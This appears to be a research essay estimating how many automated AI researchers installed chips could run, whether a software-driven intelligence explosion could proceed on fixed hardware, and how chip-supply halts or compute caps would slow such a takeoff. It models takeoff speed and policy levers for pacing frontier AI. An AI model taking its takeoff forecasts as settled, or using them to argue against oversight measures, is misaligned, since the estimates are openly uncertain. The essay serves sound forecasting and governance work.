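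Today's most capable models need roughly 11 to 57 times as much hardware per agent as DeepSeek V4 Pro, based on estimates in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026). The paper estimates that all the AI chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run 1.9 billion DeepSeek V4 Pro agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees because agents don't stop at night or at weekends. With the most capable models, the same chips would supply the hours of only 140 to 700 million employees. At that ratio, OpenAI could run about 1 to 5 million such agents at once, which would work as many hours as 4 to 20 million full-time employees.

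This isn't quite the same quantity as the 44 million above, because an hour of an agent's running time may be worth more or less than an hour of human work. Still, the two estimates are surprisingly close given how differently they were made.

Estimates based on actual bills are lower. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that the creator of OpenClaw, a popular agent, ran up that bill with 100 coding agents. That is about $13,000 per agent a month, or about $3,000 with a cheaper setup. At those rates, half of OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 would pay for between 160,000 and 690,000 agents. This range is probably too low, because OpenAI charges customers much more than it spends on the computing. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million output tokens, 19 trillion tokens a day would have sold for about $70 billion a year,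 roughly five times what OpenAI was then spending on all its compute.

### Most of the capacity is in the newest chips

The benchmark also shows how far a count in H100e can understate how many agents newer chips can run. A GB300 has roughly 2.5 times the 8-bit computing power of an H200 but ran 41 times as many agents. For this reason, Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposes an index that includes memory and communication between chips.

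Blackwells provided about 63% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. If they performed like GB300s on this test, they provided more than 95% of OpenAI's capacity to run agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. In that case, a supply cut that kept every Blackwell out of OpenAI's data centres would have left it with over a third of its computing power but less than 5% of its capacity to run these agents.

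The real gap is probably smaller. Nvidia tuned the GB300 for the benchmark, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself and warned that a better setup might improve the H200's score. A developer could also use its older chips for experiments or to run smaller models. But the gap may be even wider for very large models. Nvidia puts the GB300's throughput per megawatt at up to 15 times the H200's on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times on Kimi K3. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters, and Quilici and colleagues consider it similar in size to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models.

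A halt in deliveries a year or two before a takeoff could therefore remove far more automated researchers than the loss in H100e suggests.

### Counting brains instead

Older estimates divided a developer's compute by that of a human brain. One common figure for the brain is 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 9 × 10¹⁹ a day. Dividing OpenAI's 10²⁵ daily operations by that gives about 116,000 workers, which Epoch rounds to 100,000. Epoch says this is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only 70 times 100,000.

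Even the factor of 70 is too large for comparing workdays, because the brain estimate is based on 24 hours of thinking per worker per day and the token estimate on eight. Counting only working hours raises the brain estimate to about 350,000 workers and cuts the difference to a factor of 20.

Estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, so the method gives only a rough idea of what the table's multipliers mean. If replacing a researcher took as much computation as a brain performs, the count would be between those in the second and third rows. Late-2026 chips could still run hundreds of thousands of automated researchers or more.

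### How much AI research AI already does

All these numbers describe what the chips could support. Developers have started to publish how much AI they actually use in research, and it is far less.

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Until June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people had worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 agent-workdays means 24.8 hours of agents running, often several at once, for each eight-hour human day. Because the ratio measures running time, it doesn't mean that agents did three times as much research as people.

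The median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices the company charges customers, and the 90th percentile was over $7,000. Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the researchers' spending had recently been doubling about every month.

OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output, and people still chose the research priorities.

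Anthropic estimates that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, sorted them into categories and had its model Claude rate how much AI contributed to each. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. By August, it at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

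Claude rated its own contribution, so the 26% figure needs outside checking. A share of tasks also differs from a share of progress, because a few decisions about what to study can matter more than hundreds of routine jobs. Anthropic tested that kind of judgement by having Claude choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. METR (2026) warned in July that AI's contributions are hard to measure against human effort, and that successes are more likely to be reported than failures.

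### Chips or abilities

OpenAI's researchers were probably using a few percent of the company's inference capacity at most, which suggests that developers have the chips to run more automated researchers, but the models aren't yet good enough to be worth running in larger numbers. If OpenAI's research organisation had 10,000 members, as many as Epoch counted at all the frontier developers together, and each used 3.1 agent-workdays a day, they would use 31,000 a day in total. A million agents running around the clock would supply 3 million agent-workdays a day, and even the lowest estimate from actual bills, 160,000 agents, would supply 480,000.

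OpenAI could have given the researchers much more compute. At $50 billion a year, it spends about $137 million a day on compute, enough to give nearly 20,000 researchers $7,000 each per day. The more likely limit in August was the models' ability to work without help, because a researcher can supervise only so many agents that need correcting partway through their work. For now, the models' abilities seem to limit fully automated research more than compute does.

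Chips are still scarce in other ways. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of chips to produce them, so each additional agent takes capacity from a customer who wants it. Researchers also compete for chips to run experiments. In August 2026, OpenAI imposed security restrictions on research with its new Astra model, and use of Astra-class models in the affected training work fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly moved other models onto the chips, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

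The balance could also shift quickly. If agent use kept doubling every month, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten months, and OpenAI's researchers would reach the limits of its chips during 2027. Growth this fast rarely lasts that long, and some of the rise in spending may come from more expensive models. But agent use could go from a small share of a company's compute to a large one in only a few doublings.

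### Why a head count overstates research output

Forty-four million digital workers would not produce 4,400 times as much research as 10,000 people. One reason is that the figure holds only if the models can do every part of the job. If AI writes code a hundred times faster but human researchers still choose which experiments to run, they will soon spend most of their time choosing. OpenAI expects that as automation advances, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort.

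Copies of the same model also tend to have the same ideas. Human researchers differ in their training and hunches, but a thousand copies of one model may propose many of the same experiments and miss the same errors. Giving the copies different instructions reduces this overlap, and they can share what they learn much faster than people can, but the millionth copy is still likely to add much less than the thousandth.

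The automated researchers would all need chips for their experiments too. If OpenAI used its other 3 million H100e entirely for research, each of 44 million digital workers would have about a fifteenth of a chip, whereas 10,000 human researchers sharing the same chips would have 300 each. An automated researcher can do some useful work without experiments, such as finding bugs or making existing code run faster, but most new ideas in AI need testing.

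Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* assumes, as a very rough guess, that developers use about 60% of their compute to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% to run experiments. It argues that experiments already limit progress, so running automated researchers on the chips that experiments need would be counterproductive. By this reasoning, developers should run no automated researchers if the AI's ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers.

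That conclusion depends on where the chips come from. On the same 60/30/10 split, a developer that diverted a tenth of the chips serving its customers could run automated researchers on 6% of its compute without taking any from its experiments. On OpenAI's late-2026 holdings, 6% would be about 360,000 H100e, enough for about 5 million digital workers by Epoch's median estimate. The automated researchers could also improve the experiments by catching mistakes before a run begins or stopping a failed run early. The argument is much stronger against running tens of millions of copies than against running the first hundred thousand.

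### Enough chips for which researchers

If automated researchers need about as much compute as today's agents, the inference chips already installed can run more than enough of them. OpenAI alone could match the frontier developers' 10,000 staff even if each automated researcher needed 4,000 times as many tokens per task as in Epoch's median. At 100 times as many, it could run 440,000, far more than any developer could hire. Step 2 of the argument, that the installed base can run enough researchers to speed up research greatly, looks sound in these cases as far as inference goes.

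The case for installed chips looks weaker if the first AI that can replace a top researcher takes a very large amount of compute to run. *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* explains how this could happen. Models can often solve harder problems by using more inference compute on each one, so a developer's AI might match top human experts early, but only by using a lot of compute on every task.

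In the post's scenario, an AI costs ten times as much as a human expert paid $300 an hour and works about four times as many hours. A developer with $15 million worth of compute an hour could then run the equivalent of only 20,000 experts. With OpenAI's actual budget for 2026, about $5.7 million an hour, the number falls to about 7,600, and running them would take all of OpenAI's compute.

A few thousand tireless top experts could still speed up research a good deal, but running them would leave no chips for experiments or customers. More chips would then be very valuable, because doubling the number of chips would double the number of experts.

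This shortage might not last long. According to the post, GPT-4o mini was roughly as capable as GPT-4 and about 100 times cheaper after a year and a half of progress, or about 20-fold cheaper each year. The author acknowledges choosing a striking example but expects AI-assisted research to bring even faster progress. If costs fell 50-fold in a year, chips that had run 20,000 expert equivalents could run a million. In a reply to a comment, the author says the shortage could plausibly last three months or less.

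A year of OpenAI's usual fourfold growth in compute would raise the number of experts from 20,000 to only 80,000. If software improves as quickly as the post predicts, it would relieve a shortage of automated researchers much sooner than new chips could. A halt in chip deliveries would hurt a developer most during those first months, when each researcher still takes a lot of compute to run, but few of the blocked chips would have been running by then.

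## Whether AI research can accelerate without more chips

Running automated researchers on the installed chips would speed up AI research once, but in a takeoff research has to keep getting faster. Better software helps because it lets the same chips do more research. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more effort, which makes the acceleration harder to sustain.

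### The condition for acceleration

Eth and Davidson explain the balance with an invented example in which all progress comes from writing papers. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes a paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software. After two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so progress slows.

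If each doubling needs only 50% more work than the last, the work grows from two papers to three and then to four and a half. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and an endless series of them would fit into eight months. Software has limits, so the doublings would eventually stop, but it could improve a great deal first.

The returns to software research, *r*, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling efficiency once requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). The workforce doubles over the same period, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. With chips fixed, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Each doubling takes 37% less time than the last at an *r* of 3, and 35% more time at an *r* of 0.7.

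One can roughly estimate *r* from past data by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the number of human researchers grew. Eth and Davidson collected Epoch AI's estimates for several fields. The most relevant is image recognition, with an *r* of 1.4 and a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for solvers for logic problems, but that software mostly doesn't use the methods behind today's AI.

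These figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after a model's main training, so Eth and Davidson raised their best guess for AI software to between 1 and 4. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because the number of chips grew throughout the period and that growth may have caused some of the improvement. They put the chance of a software-driven takeoff at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI has fully automated research, the stock of chips stays fixed and people don't intervene.

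Software could improve rapidly for a time even if *r* is below 1. If the first doubling took a month and *r* were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson consider that roughly comparable to recent progress from software and hardware together.

### How long a takeoff might last

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated what happens after full automation. Their starting point is an AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which increases the labour going into research 900-fold. They had to guess three quantities:

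- **The initial jump.** Software progress becomes 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. Surveys of AI researchers pointed to a jump of 10 to 28 times, but weaker AI systems will probably have made some of the easy gains already.
- **Returns to research.** The median *r* is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.
- **Room for improvement.** Software can become between a million (10⁶) and 10¹⁶ times more efficient before it reaches its limits.

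The table gives their estimated chances of compressing several years of AI progress into a short period.

| Progress, measured at the recent pace | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

These are years of overall AI progress, and Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software. Getting three years' worth in one year on fixed chips therefore requires software to advance at six times its recent pace. The median jump is eightfold, so a developer could reach that pace without further acceleration, and the 60% depends heavily on the jump. At an *r* of 1.2, with their penalty for researchers duplicating each other's work, each doubling initially takes only about 3% less time than the last.

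The estimate of *r* is also fragile, because changing any one of the judgements behind it could push it below 1. Davidson and Houlden began with the 1.4 from image recognition and raised it to about 4 to include the gains it misses. They lowered it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, then to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever-larger machines to design algorithms for. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 because they expected returns to worsen by the end of the decade.

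Others expect a faster takeoff. In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI goes from a roughly similar starting point to a researcher far better than any human in about eight months. Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 20% chance of an even faster takeoff.

Training time could lengthen all these forecasts. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first new model takes two months to train and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, total training time stays under 20 months, however many models are trained. If each takes 75% as long, the limit is eight months. They cite an estimate by Davidson that retraining would make the path to superhuman AI one to three times as long. A takeoff that would otherwise take four months could then last a year, long enough for many more chips to arrive.

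Davidson and Houlden's forecasts also assume that enough AI labour can always make up for a lack of chips to experiment on.

### Why experiments might hold research back

Automated researchers who share a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other. Applied to AI research, with equal weights, it is:

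pace of progress = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*K* is experiment compute and *L* is research labour, whether human or AI. Both equal 1 today, so the pace is also 1. The parameter ρ sets how well one input can replace the other. Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and a shortage of either input limits the pace. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*, and more labour can always compensate for fewer chips.

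If chips stay fixed while labour grows without limit and ρ is negative, *L*^ρ approaches zero and the pace of research approaches (½)^(1/ρ), which is 2^(−1/ρ). Research can never go faster than that, no matter how many automated researchers a developer runs or how clever they are. The table shows how quickly the pace approaches this ceiling.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
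|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Researchers at Epoch AI used this reasoning to argue against a software-driven takeoff. They cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about six times today's pace. They expected a takeoff under those conditions to end before software became ten times more efficient. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, economic estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings of about 2 to 100 times today's pace.

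Research can stop accelerating well before it nears its ceiling. With σ at 1, 10% more labour always makes research about 5% faster. With ρ at −0.2 and 900 times today's labour, another 10% makes it only 2% faster. *r* falls in the same proportion, so Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 would drop to about 0.5. Even a ρ of −0.05 would lower *r* to about 1, and research would then stop speeding up, though it would still run more than 20 times faster than before. These figures overstate the drop somewhat, because Davidson and Houlden already lowered *r* to account for fixed experiment compute. Still, a σ only slightly below 1 could limit a takeoff to a single large increase in research speed.

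### Whether experiments can get cheaper

The calculation assumes that a fixed number of chips can run only a fixed number of experiments. Davidson's best reply is that if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs to the formula would then grow as software improves. Doubling both doubles the pace whatever ρ is, so there would be no ceiling on the pace.

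A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter can't be done with small models and little compute. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers need tests close in size to the largest training runs. Better algorithms don't let researchers run more of these tests if developers use every gain to make their largest models more capable, because the tests then have to become more demanding too.

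Davidson replies that for a decade, training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips. The world can now run fewer experiments near the size of the largest training runs, yet algorithms have kept improving. Researchers can also learn a lot from smaller tests. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Both points count against a strict bottleneck, but neither shows that progress would continue at the same rate on fixed chips. The number of researchers was also rising over that decade, and larger machines made some new algorithms worthwhile for the first time.

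Davidson also doubts that estimates from studies of manufacturing apply to AI research. In those studies the ratio of labour to capital typically changed by a factor of about two, whereas automation could change it by a factor of thousands. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

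Finally, he finds it implausible that the ceiling is below ten times today's pace, because abundant labour could save compute in many ways. Automated researchers could catch mistakes, stop failed runs early, and work on tools and prompts that need little training. This is an informed judgement based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and nobody has measured the ceiling.

Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%. He defines this as a rise of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute (actual compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) within a year, without more hardware. Effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, so this would be at least five years of progress at the recent rate in one year. Eth and Davidson's estimate of 30% to 60% is higher partly because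 it counts any takeoff that keeps accelerating for a while.

### What developers' spending shows

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ for AI research using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ as the percentage by which a company's compute per employee rises when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. The rise is larger if the company can easily replace researchers with compute.

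The first model gave a σ of 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies had increased their compute per employee by proportionally more. If σ is that high, a shortage of chips wouldn't stop a takeoff.

Their second model replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. Training runs grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to a researcher's wage, even though compute itself got cheaper. The companies nonetheless spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that researchers couldn't replace the experiments. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding near-frontier experiments doesn't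 increase research output.

The data are too weak to settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. Once the second model controls for training compute, only headcount can still change the compute-to-staff ratio. The result of about zero therefore contains almost no information about experiments, and Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong.

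The first estimate suffers less from this, but its headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of its wages are guesses from job advertisements and salary websites. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, which suggests a very different split from the one Whitfill and Wu assumed. A constant error in that split wouldn't bias the results, but a split that changed over time would.

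### Two ways to fall short

Even if experiments needed no compute, automated research might not accelerate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research the AI gets from each chip on those tasks.

For AI research to accelerate without more chips, AI efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit how fast research can go. Improving capability alone spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks, so the effective number of automated researchers doesn't grow.

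For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that AI needs about 2.5 times less compute each year to do the same work, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. On the model's logarithmic scale, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86. Their ratio gives returns of 1.07, just above the threshold of 1, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

Tadepalli measures capability with METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting estimate of returns is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

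Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Tadepalli cautions against reading the 49% as the probability of a takeoff, because the inputs are noisy and come from the period before AI did much research.

The model leaves out the compute used for experiments. Its σ, set at 0.61, describes only how well one research task can replace another. The 49% therefore does not account for the possibility that automated researchers would run short of chips to test their ideas on. If they did, a takeoff would be less likely than the simulations suggest.

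### How fast software is improving

Tadepalli's result depends more on the rate of efficiency progress than on all the other inputs combined, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the training compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many models and tests on a single scale to measure progress over longer periods. Based on that work, Epoch AI reports a sixfold fall each year.

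MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold per year for models released between 2023 and 2025. It tracks the models that set a new low for the compute used to reach each level. Developers who are catching up can learn from stronger existing models, so this rate may be a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

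Some algorithms help only in very large models. Tadepalli cites a study in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They found that nearly all of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 came from changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. Changes whose benefits don't depend on size improved efficiency only about 2.6-fold over the whole period.

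The table shows what each rate would mean for the returns to efficiency if research staff grew at Tadepalli's 0.86.

| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, gains independent of size | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |
| Tadepalli's combined estimate | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.3 |
| Epoch AI | 6-fold | 2.1 |
| MIRI, catching up | 16- to 60-fold | 3.2 to 4.8 |

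The last column is only a rough guide, because most of these rates describe training, whereas Tadepalli's condition concerns the compute needed to run AI researchers. The lowest estimate would rule out a takeoff on fixed chips, and the highest would make a fast one likely.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that algorithms that work only at large scale weaken the case for such an explosion. He guesses that the effect is small, because he thinks AI companies measure their progress every few months and training runs don't grow much in that time. Outsiders could check this only if companies published those measurements.

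Much of the improvement may come from better data rather than from algorithms in the narrow sense. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's published methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. Automated researchers could keep improving data without more chips by filtering it or writing new material. But Patel and Han's training runs were very small, and the same split may not hold for frontier models.

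### Work that has to happen in order

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, questions whether even a good estimate of *r* can settle the matter. Estimates of *r* come from a period when the research workforce grew severalfold. Automation could multiply it by thousands, and those researchers would need ways to divide up the work, avoid repeating it and combine their results.

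Trammell distinguishes three cases. If methods for working in parallel improve as fast as the supply of AI labour grows, the usual condition still holds and an *r* above 1 leads to an explosion. If they improve more slowly than the labour supply grows but faster than the technology as a whole, the explosion still comes but takes longer. If they improve only as fast as the technology, automation raises the pace of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

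Trammell expects a large one-off gain when AI takes over research, because AI researchers can share information easily. Nobody has measured how quickly the limit would rise after that. He suggests giving the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, to larger and larger groups of agents and watching for the point where extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work.

Experiments have a similar limit. Steps in a training run depend on earlier steps, so more chips let a developer run more experiments at once but don't necessarily shorten each one, as faster chips would. If this limit slows a takeoff, a modest delivery of new, faster chips might speed it up more than a large number of old ones.

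### Getting more from each experiment

Recent evidence suggests that AI is getting better at using scarce experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results. They gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. Each attempt could use a single H100 for up to 40 hours. The same coding agent carried out everyone's experiments, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison.

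Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experiment compute as the best human attempt, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If a 2.3-fold gain applied to all of a developer's experiments, it would be equivalent to having 2.3 times as many chips to run them. With ρ at −0.4, the ceiling would rise from about 6 times today's pace to about 13 times.

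Several things limit how far this result applies to frontier research. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked answers. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, about the size of a frontier model's, uses more than 300,000 times as much computation as one of their attempts. Their efficiency figure also measures time saved on one chip, which isn't the same as needing fewer chips. The models were reaching expert-level results much sooner, but when Jaffe and Sherburn compared only the final results, ignoring how much compute each model had used, they found no acceleration.

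Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said that many used far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

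Anthropic probably had chips equivalent to 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. Running at 30% of peak performance, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in two to four days, depending on the number format. Half of them could in principle complete 50 to 100 runs of that size in a year. Real experiments would use the chips less efficiently, and the next models may be larger, but a developer that can repeat a full training run dozens of times a year has a lot of room to test ideas at close to full size.

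Kaplan's statement doesn't show that algorithms would keep improving without more chips. Anthropic discovered its algorithmic improvements while its compute was growing several-fold a year, and he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace has the same limitation. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But that extrapolation starts from a period when Anthropic was adding chips rapidly. In Tadepalli's analysis of METR's report, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under that formula, doubling AI labour alone makes software progress about 1.5 times faster, while doubling compute as well makes it twice as fast.

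Given the new evidence, a strict experiment bottleneck like the one in Whitfill and Wu's second model looks unlikely. A large initial jump on fixed chips seems more likely than not once AI can do nearly all of the research. The chance that progress would then keep accelerating is close to even at best, because *r* may be barely above 1 before accounting for limits on experiments and parallel work.

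### What a shortage of experiments would mean for chip policy

The harder it is to replace experiments with labour, the more each chip matters. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is 1, a developer with 1,000 times today's research labour would see its research slow by 29% if its experiment compute were halved. If σ is about 0.71 (ρ = −0.4), halving the compute would slow research by 48%, and doubling it would make research 1.9 times as fast.

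If the need to run experiments slowed a takeoff, the takeoff would also last longer, so more of the chips delivered after it began would arrive in time to affect it. Stopping those deliveries would then slow research noticeably, and so would rules about how companies use the chips they already have. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that an intelligence explosion would come a year later if, from January 2027, companies could use no more than 15% of their compute to make AI more capable. A cap like this could slow research even if chip deliveries continued.

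Even research held back by experiments could move quickly. At a ρ of −0.4, software could advance at almost five times its recent pace, giving close to two and a half years of overall AI progress in one year. A government that waited for the takeoff to begin before restricting chip supply would still miss much of the change.

If labour can easily replace experiments, stopping chip deliveries during a takeoff slows research much less, but stopping them earlier still helps. A developer that enters the takeoff with half as many chips of every kind can run half as many automated researchers and half as many experiments. In the formula, this halves the pace of research at any value of ρ, so a four-month takeoff would take eight months.

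## How much new chips add during a takeoff

Halving a developer's chips before a takeoff would roughly halve the pace of its research. Whether a halt in supply could leave a developer with half the chips it would otherwise have depends mainly on how fast the installed base is growing and how long before the takeoff the halt begins.

The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If a base grows steadily at *g*-fold a year, then after *m* months it has grown by a factor of

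*g*^(*m*/12)

With *g* at 2.6, new chips add 8% to the base in one month, 27% in three months, 61% in six and 160% in twelve.

In a short takeoff, software could add far more than new chips do. Davidson and Houlden's median guess was that full automation would make software progress eight times faster. If software normally becomes three times as efficient each year, it would become nine times as efficient in three months at the faster pace. New chips would add 27% over the same period.

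New chips seem much more important if we look backwards at the same growth rate. For every 10 units of computing power at the start of a year, there are 26 at the end. So 16 of the 26, or 62%, are less than a year old, and 85% are less than two years old. Changing the supply of new chips therefore has little effect during a short takeoff but a large effect in the years before it.

Past sales show the same pattern. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates imply that Nvidia sold about 3.5 million H100e between the start of 2022 and September 2024, with 73% of that coming in the final twelve months. The true share was slightly lower because these figures leave out chips sold before 2022.

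### Whether growth stays this fast

The 2.6-fold figure covers a single year, and growth has been slowing. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023 but have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the stock's growth will also settle at about 2.5-fold a year.

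Sales may be slowing further, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia recently began shipping its next generation, Rubin, but Epoch AI notes that it had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026.

Individual developers and sites can grow faster than the world total. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, and Anthropic's spending on compute is growing at the same rate. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) found that the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year.

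The table shows how much the growth rate matters. The last column assumes that a halt stops new installations at once.

| Annual growth | Added in 3 months | Added in 12 months | Share of base under a year old | Base left by a halt two years earlier, as a share of what it would have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11% | 50% | 33% | 44% |
| 2-fold | 19% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 2.6-fold | 27% | 160% | 62% | 15% |
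| 3-fold | 32% | 200% | 67% | 11% |
| 4-fold | 41% | 300% | 75% | 6% |

The slower rates at the top of the table are also possible. If growth continues at 2.6-fold a year, companies will have bought about 52 million H100e by the end of 2026, including about 11 million in the last quarter. If sales then stayed at 11 million a quarter, the total would grow 1.85-fold in 2027 and 1.46-fold in 2028. Much of the case for acting early on supply depends on sales continuing to rise.

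### From wafer to working chip

A halt in supply doesn't affect data centres immediately, because many chips are already on their way. The number still to arrive depends on which stage of the supply chain halts.

Nvidia designs its processors, and TSMC makes them on silicon wafers. Google's TPUs are made in a similar way, but Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Other companies make the high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. A packaging plant joins the memory and the processor. Server makers then build the finished chips into servers or racks. According to Epoch AI, firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most Nvidia servers. A common design for the newer chips puts 72 in one rack.

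| Stage | Rough time |
|---|---|
| Making the processor wafer (and memory, in parallel) | 3 to 5 months |
| Joining processor and memory, then testing | 1 to 2 months |
| Assembling the server | a few weeks |
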